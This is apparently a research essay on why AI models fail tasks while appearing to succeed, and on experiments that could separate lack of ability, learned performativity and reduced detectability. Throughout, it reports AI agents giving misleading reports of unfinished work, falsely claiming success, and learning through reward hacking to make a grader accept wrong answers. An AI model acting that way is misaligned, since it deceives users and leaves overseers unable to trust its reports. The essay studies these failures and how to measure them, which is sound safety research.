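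Greenblatt's reports contain evidence that doesn't depend on asking the model a question. The agents fairly often mentioned what they had left out, but in a place or a form that made it easy to miss. Some listed the missing work in a limitations section without making clear that they had just skipped it, or that they had used an approach they knew didn't work. If an agent mentioned a gap in its report, it had that information available while writing, so lack of awareness can't explain why the rest of the report implied that the job was done. Poor judgement about what matters to the user still could.

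In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 to write a separate report after its ordinary answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded this confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the answer. When the answer had misled the user or left out a shortcoming, the model often confessed to it, and training made its confessions modestly more honest.

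The modest gain suggests that the model already had much of the ability to report its faults but wasn't using it in its ordinary answers. Feng and colleagues cite this work as evidence that rewarding admissions can be effective, as long as developers know in advance what they want the model to report and can score it reliably. The confession will still omit any mistake that the model can't recognise even when asked.

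### Where an admission breaks down

A model's silence about a failure is also poor evidence that it hasn't registered the failure. Feng and colleagues' Countdown models differed greatly in how often they admitted failure after the same training. The models had learned to begin a failure report in a new paragraph after their last attempt. Across 40 combinations of trained model and report wording, the median probability of reaching a point where such a report could begin was about 95%. How often an admission followed varied widely, so a lack of opportunity doesn't explain why some models stayed silent.

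The researchers then cut off failed attempts at this point, in some cases added something, and had the model continue. These are the average results for their main training procedure.

| What the model continued from | Failures admitted |
|---|---|
| Its own uninterrupted response | 71.0% |
| The cut, with nothing added | 76.1% |
| The cut, with a paragraph break added | 83.0% |

The paragraph break also made the trained models' admission rates more alike, reducing their standard deviation from about 16 points to 7, although it contained no information about the puzzle. When the researchers added a message that a verifier had found the attempt incorrect, the average rate rose by less than 3 points, which could be chance, and the models' rates became no more alike. Adding the first two words of an admission raised the rate by 14 points over the paragraph break alone, and adding the first third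 of the sentence raised it by 17.

If the models had stayed silent only because they did not register that they had failed, the verifier's message should have helped more. Something about starting the report seems to have mattered more than evidence of the failure. Two of the larger models, which have 7 billion weights, rarely disclosed failures on their own, but did so in 97% and 100% of continuations once the researchers supplied enough of the report's opening.

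Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish that the models had recognised their errors. A language model can complete a sentence that begins "I was unable" because that is how such sentences usually continue. The researchers supplied these openings after failed attempts, so the results don't show how often the same words would lead a model to admit failure after a correct answer. The paragraph break was also artificial, because the models had less than a 0.1% chance of producing one at that exact point. Feng and colleagues also note that a message from outside may not have the same effect as a model recognising the error itself.

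If adding a blank line can raise how often a model admits its errors, some of its silence probably comes from how it learned to format its responses, because a blank line has no bearing on whether the model registered its error or benefits from hiding it. The tests therefore weaken the idea that silence must mean the model either missed the error or is hiding it.

### Warning the user and doing the task

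Proof that a model had registered its failure would not show that it could have succeeded. In Di Cicco's programming tasks, when the model's first program failed, the model received its code again with the error output and an instruction to fix the fault. It had up to four more attempts. The model therefore had clear evidence of each failure and could in principle have told a user about it, but it eventually solved only 20 of the 266 tasks that it failed at first.

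Sometimes recognising an error does make success possible. Yang and Jia took cases where Llama 3.1 had made a mistake partway through a school maths problem and steered the model towards doubt at that point. In 20% of them, it went back and reached the right answer. In those cases the model could solve the problem but lacked the doubt that would have led it to try again, while in the other 80% doubt alone wasn't enough.

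Evidence that a model registered its failure can therefore settle whether it could have warned the user. If it could have, the detection rate $d$ could have been higher for a user who relies on the model's own report, but the failure rate $f$ might not have been any lower. For example, when Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 whether it had converted his program, it answered that it had not. This showed that it could have told him so in its report, which counts against capability shortfall as an explanation of the misleading report. Finishing the conversion may still have been beyond the model.

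## What evidence would decide between the views

Companies mostly count the failures that people notice, such as complaints and rejected outputs. Neither a fall in that count nor a rise in approvals can show whether the model fails less often or its failures have become harder to notice.

Suppose customers reject 24% of a model's outputs before a new round of training and 12% after it. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose they never reject a correct output, so the rejection rate is the failure rate $f$ times the detection rate $d$. Two very different models could produce the 12% rejection rate.

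| | $f$ | $d$ | Rejected | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 60% | 24% | 16% |
| After, if the work got better | 20% | 60% | 12% | 8% |
| After, if failures got harder to notice | 40% | 30% | 12% | 28% |

The share of outputs that mislead customers halves in one case and nearly doubles in the other. The company couldn't tell which model it has by collecting more rejections. Gadrich and Katriel (2017) explain in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* that the counts from a single inspector depend only on the defect rate multiplied by the detection rate. Statisticians call the two rates unidentifiable because no amount of the same data can separate them.

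Even a count of zero failures is weak evidence that a model is working correctly. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, an automatic pass-or-fail check reported no failures, but human readers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, so it would have reported zero failures no matter how many orders were wrong.

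An AI judge in the same system wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but nothing connected these notes to the pass-or-fail check. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance whether "detected" means that an evaluator noticed a problem or that it rejected the output, since noticing a problem doesn't help the customer if nobody acts on it.

Researchers can recover the failure rate if they know how accurate the evaluator is. With $R$ as the rejection rate, the approval formula rearranges to

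$$f=\frac{R-a}{d-a}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an equivalent correction for AI judges, with $d$ and $a$ measured on a sample of outputs with known answers. For example, if an evaluator with a $d$ of 60% and an $a$ of 10% rejects 25% of outputs, the failure rate is 30%. If training then lowers $d$ to 30% and changes nothing else, rejections fall to 16%. Anyone who still uses the old $d$ in the correction will calculate a failure rate of 12%, though the true rate is still 30%.

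Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's $d-a$ was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3. In one such comparison, applying the same correction for judge errors to both models favoured the less accurate one with high confidence. The models came from different developers, so this doesn't show that training lowers detection. But the detectability view implies that training could cause the same problem, so an experiment has to measure $d$ separately for each version of a model.

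### Three questions in place of one

People usually ask whether a model couldn't do a task or was only trying to look successful. On the detectability view, this combines three questions that need different evidence.

To learn whether the model could have succeeded, which is a question about $f$, researchers can give the same model the same task with better prompting or more time. To learn whether training lowered detection, $d$, they need the same evaluators to judge the model's work before and after training. They can test whether the model could have warned the user by asking it directly or by training it to confess.

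The answers can come in any combination. A model might be unable to finish a task, fail more convincingly than it did before training, and still be able to say that it failed if asked.

### Four experiments and what each view predicts

Four experiments could separate the views. The predictions for the two-by-two experiment describe the models after training.

| Experiment | Capability shortfall | Learned performativity | Detectability view |
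|---|---|---|---|
| **Before and after:** the same reviewers judge failures of matched difficulty from before and after reward training | $d$ stays about the same | $d$ falls, and $f$ may rise where the training grader is weak | $d$ falls, while $f$ stays the same (strong version) or falls by less (moderate version) |
| **Two by two:** the model has or lacks what it needs, and its training grader is weak or strong | $f$ depends mainly on what the model has | A weak grader leads to a higher $f$ even when the model has what it needs | A weak grader leads to a lower $d$, mostly where the model lacks what it needs |
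| **Checkability:** equally hard tasks differ in how easily people can check them | $f$ is the same, and training doesn't widen the gap in $d$ | $f$ is higher on the tasks that are hard to check | $f$ is the same, and training widens the gap in $d$ |
| **Elicitation:** the model gets stronger encouragement or help to show what it can do | Success hardly rises | Success rises clearly | Success hardly rises at the competence boundary |

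The before-and-after experiment is the most direct way to distinguish the detectability view from capability shortfall. It is less useful for distinguishing the detectability view from learned performativity, which also predicts a fall in $d$. Elicitation can identify learned performativity but can't separate the other two views. Researchers would therefore need to combine at least two of the experiments.

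### How many failures a before-and-after test needs

In this experiment, a model attempts the same tasks before and after reward training, and researchers check every output against a reliable standard. They then mix failures with correct outputs and show them to reviewers who don't know which version of the model produced each one. Researchers need the correct outputs to measure false alarms and to keep reviewers from learning to reject everything.

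Suppose researchers want to tell a detection rate of 50% from one of 35%. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one (80% power). A standard formula gives the number of failures they need from each version:

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[d_1(1-d_1)+d_2(1-d_2)]}{(d_1-d_2)^2}$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. With $d_1=0.50$ and $d_2=0.35$, the result is 167, or about 170 known failures per version. If one output in five fails, the researchers must fully check about 850 outputs from each version, or 1,700 in total.

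Harder tasks require fewer outputs. At the boundary, where perhaps 60% of outputs fail, about 280 outputs per version would be enough. Smaller effects require many more failures, about 1,560 per version to tell 50% from 45%.

Wen and colleagues ran the closest published version of this experiment. For each task, they randomly chose 250 questions: about 100 that both versions of the model got right, about 100 that both got wrong, and 50 that only one got right. By the formula, finding the fall in detection they observed takes about 65 failures per version on the reading task and about 107 on the programming task. The 100 or so questions that both versions got wrong were therefore more than enough for reading, but slightly too few for programming.

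The researchers also screened their reviewers. They hired 45 people for the reading task and kept 35, and hired 20 for programming and kept 10. Some of the people they dropped had blindly agreed with the model. Ordinary users aren't screened this way, so they would probably catch fewer failures than these reviewers did.

The reviewers' instructions must also stay the same for both versions. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two AI models on finding 145 verified errors in scientific manuscripts. The models found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% with a prompt that emphasised verification.

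Testing one trained model isn't enough to decide between the views, because repeated training runs can differ widely. In Feng and colleagues' main experiment, the rate at which models disclosed failures had a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points across runs. If the detection rate varied as much, researchers would need about 15 training runs to have an 80% chance of finding a true average fall of 15 points. Checking more outputs from a single run would measure that run more accurately, but wouldn't show whether it was typical.

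The experiment also needs a comparison model that receives the same amount of extra training on example answers, without a reward. If its failures become just as hard to notice, greater fluency is probably responsible. Wen and colleagues had no such comparison model.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) provides related evidence. Training on correctness alone produced solutions very different from those people write, and reviewers with limited time had difficulty evaluating them. This suggests that neglect can make work harder to check. But the difficulty could mean that reviewers missed more errors or that they rejected more correct solutions, and only missed errors would support a fall in $d$.

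### Separating what the model has from what the grader can see

The two-by-two experiment needs four versions of the same training, one for each combination of what the model and the grader see. In a reading task, each would see either the full story or a small part of it. The re-test with full stories covered only two of these combinations.

The most informative combination is a model with the full story and a grader without it. The model could learn to answer correctly, but the grader would have trouble telling a right answer from a persuasive wrong one. Learned performativity predicts that this model will fail more often than a model that also has the full story but is trained with a better grader. Capability shortfall predicts little difference in failure rate, since both models have what they need to answer correctly. The detectability view predicts that most of the difference will be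 in how often reviewers catch the remaining failures.

When the model lacks the story and the grader has it, every view predicts many failures, but this combination can separate concealment from neglect. The grader won't reward a convincing wrong answer, so a fall in $d$ would point to neglect. The model should also be allowed to say that the text doesn't contain the answer, which Wen and colleagues' models could not do.

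*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested the effect of the grader without varying what the model knew. A model graded its own answers and trained on those grades, without being given the correct answers. Its accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to make the grader answer "Yes" to wrong solutions. Including correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the drop in accuracy.

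The late rise in $f$ fits learned performativity, because the model had been solving more of the problems earlier in training. It contradicts the strong version of the detectability view for this set-up. However, the collapse came only after the researchers had trained the model far past the point where accuracy stopped improving. Developers who tracked accuracy on problems with known answers would probably have stopped sooner. The views could each be right at different stages of training, so a full two-by-two experiment should record $f$ and $d$ throughout.

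### Changing how easy a task is to check

Advani's study of customer-service agents partly resembles the checkability experiment, because only the telecom customers could check the result themselves. The published counts imply that agents failed 22% of airline tasks, 22% of retail tasks and 11% of telecom tasks.

Learned performativity predicts a lower failure rate where customers can check. But the failure rate on the telecom tasks may have been lower because the tasks were easier, or because the customers' own checks helped the agents finish them.

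Advani's results from AppWorld, the set of tasks in simulated apps, show why difficulty has to be equal. Among failed runs in which the agent recorded whether it had succeeded, it claimed success in 94.5% of those with Spotify and 65.2% of those with Amazon. Advani suggests that failures are harder to hide on Amazon, where the agent has to place an order or make a payment. However, the share of these failed runs in which the agent claimed success also fell from 88.2% on the easiest tasks to 70.1% on the hardest, so a difference in difficulty could explain much of the gap between the apps.

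A better experiment would run the same airline tasks in two versions. In one, the customer could open the booking record after the agent had finished, and the agent would be told this at the start. In the other, the customer would see only the agent's message. The tasks would be equally hard in both, and the customer couldn't help the agent by checking halfway through.

Changing the conditions only when the model is in use might still miss learned performativity if it is a fixed habit. Researchers should therefore also train two copies of the model, letting the grader see the booking record for only one of them. They could then test both copies under the same conditions.

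### Trying to get more out of the same model

An elicitation experiment gives a model another chance at tasks it failed, with clearer instructions, more time or a reason to check its work. The experiment must not supply information the model needed but lacked, because success would then show only that the information was missing.

Allowing more attempts can also give a misleading result. A model that guesses right 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. If researchers pick out the right attempt, they have done part of the task themselves. They should count a task as solved only if the model submits the right final answer.

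*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) ran a small test of this kind on a multiple-choice task. The researchers told models which of their answers were wrong and let them try again. Mistral-Large and Llama 3.1 405B each corrected about 17% of their errors, and Claude 3.5 corrected 37%. Random guessing among the remaining options would have corrected 33%.

This is some evidence for capability shortfall, because knowing about an error seldom enabled the models to fix it. But two of the models did worse than random guessing, so they weren't using even the hint they had well. A stronger method might have improved their results, so researchers would need to try several kinds of encouragement before concluding that the models lack the ability.

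The same study shows why tests should measure separately whether a model answers correctly and whether it warns that an answer may be wrong. When nobody told the models which answers were wrong, they still revised wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. So they had some signal that could have supported a warning, even though their revisions didn't reliably improve the answers.

Training on true answers is a stronger form of elicitation. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a critic to say whether another model's solutions were correct. The critic learned to do this reasonably well, which the paper interprets as evidence that it already had the ability. That is plausible, but the training may also have taught it something new. The case for an existing ability would be stronger if the improvement appeared after only a few examples.

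When the researchers instead rewarded the critic for convincing an AI judge of the right verdict, it improved slowly. A model may thus recognise an error but be unable to persuade the evaluator, and a warning raises $d$ only if the evaluator believes it. People don't always act on what they notice either. The experts in *EduPanel* often recognised bad AI ratings but rarely revised their own ratings.

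### When nobody can check every output

If full checking is impractical, researchers can use capture-recapture, in which two reviewers look for failures independently and compare what they find. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to Petersen, who devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark. Gadrich and Katriel note that software testers have used it widely to estimate how many defects remain in a program.

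Suppose one reviewer finds 40 failures and another finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, which suggests a detection rate of 50%. If the second reviewer's 30 failures are half of the total, there are about 60:

$$N\approx\frac{40\times30}{20}=60$$

By the same reasoning, the first reviewer's detection rate is 20 out of 30, or 67%. The two reviewers together found 50 different failures, so about 10 remain undetected. The method therefore estimates both the number of failures and the detection rates, which can't be estimated from one reviewer's count.

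Estimating the total number of failures from the overlap between two reviewers' findings works only if the reviewers miss failures independently, and polished failures may fool both of them. Suppose there are 100 failures, of which 60 are plain and 40 are so polished that neither reviewer notices them. If the reviewers find 40 and 30 of the plain ones, with 20 in common, the estimate is 60 (40 × 30 ÷ 20), which leaves out the 40 polished failures.

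This error is particularly serious when testing the detectability view. Suppose training leaves the total at 100 but makes another 30 failures undetectable, so that only 30 plain ones remain. If the reviewers are as good as before at finding plain failures, they will find 20 and 15, with 10 in common, and the estimate will fall to 30. A researcher relying on capture-recapture would then conclude that the number of failures had halved and detection hadn't changed, when in fact the number was the same and fewer failures could be detected.

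AI reviewers often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) measured how much judges' errors overlapped, counting both missed failures and false alarms. On one type of problem, both judges were wrong on half of the items that at least one of them got wrong. These shared errors made up 11% to 13% of all items of that type, compared with the under 4% expected if the judges had erred independently. On another type of problem, the overlap was only 13%. The judges shared the most errors on the types where they were weakest, which is where the method would be most needed.

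Using a person and an AI model as the two reviewers wouldn't guarantee that their errors would be independent. *Prover-Verifier Games* trained a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that would convince a smaller AI verifier. Solutions that were harder for the verifier to catch were also harder for people to catch.

A better safeguard is to check a random sample of the outputs that both reviewers approved. Suppose the reviewers found 50 failures among 1,000 outputs and both approved the other 950. If a full check of 100 approved outputs finds 5 failures, there are probably about 48 among all 950, for a total of about 98, far more than the capture-recapture estimate of 60. Because the sample is small, the number of hidden failures could plausibly be from 16 to 107. But the estimate doesn't depend on the reviewers making different mistakes.

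For some work, such as conceptual research, nobody may be able to check even 100 outputs reliably. Researchers can then plant errors in otherwise sound work, as *EduPanel* did, and measure how many the reviewers catch. This gives $d$ and $a$ for the planted errors but not $f$, because the researchers chose how many errors to plant. It also can't show that training made the model's own errors harder to notice, unless the planted errors closely resemble them.

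### Results that would refute each view

Capability shortfall, the view that a model fails because it lacks the ability, would be wrong about a set of tasks if better encouragement, with no new information, led the model to complete most of the tasks it had failed. It would also count against this view if the model failed more often on the same tasks when people couldn't easily check the result. Quickly admitting a failure wouldn't refute this explanation, because the model could still have failed for lack of ability.

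Evidence against learned performativity would be that neither better encouragement nor a stronger training grader reduced $f$ on tasks the model had the information to do. Supporters might reply that a fixed habit doesn't respond to encouragement, but training must have produced that habit, so copies of the model trained with strong and weak graders should still differ. If the copies failed equally often and their failures were equally easy to notice, there would be little for learned performativity to explain.

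The strong version of the detectability view would be false if reward training clearly lowered the failure rate $f$ on tasks at a fixed distance from the limit of the model's ability, with that distance measured independently of $f$. The moderate version could still be true in that case, but it would be false if, across repeated runs, the same reviewers caught as many matched failures after training as before. Its claim about reward training in particular would also be false if extra training on examples lowered detection just as much.

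Researchers would need a larger experiment to show that training has little or no effect on the share of failures reviewers catch than to find a big effect. If reviewers caught half of 170 failures before training and half of 170 after it, the 95% confidence interval for the change would still run from a fall of about 11 percentage points to a rise of about 11. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 770 failures from each version of the model. Wen and colleagues had about 100 for each task.
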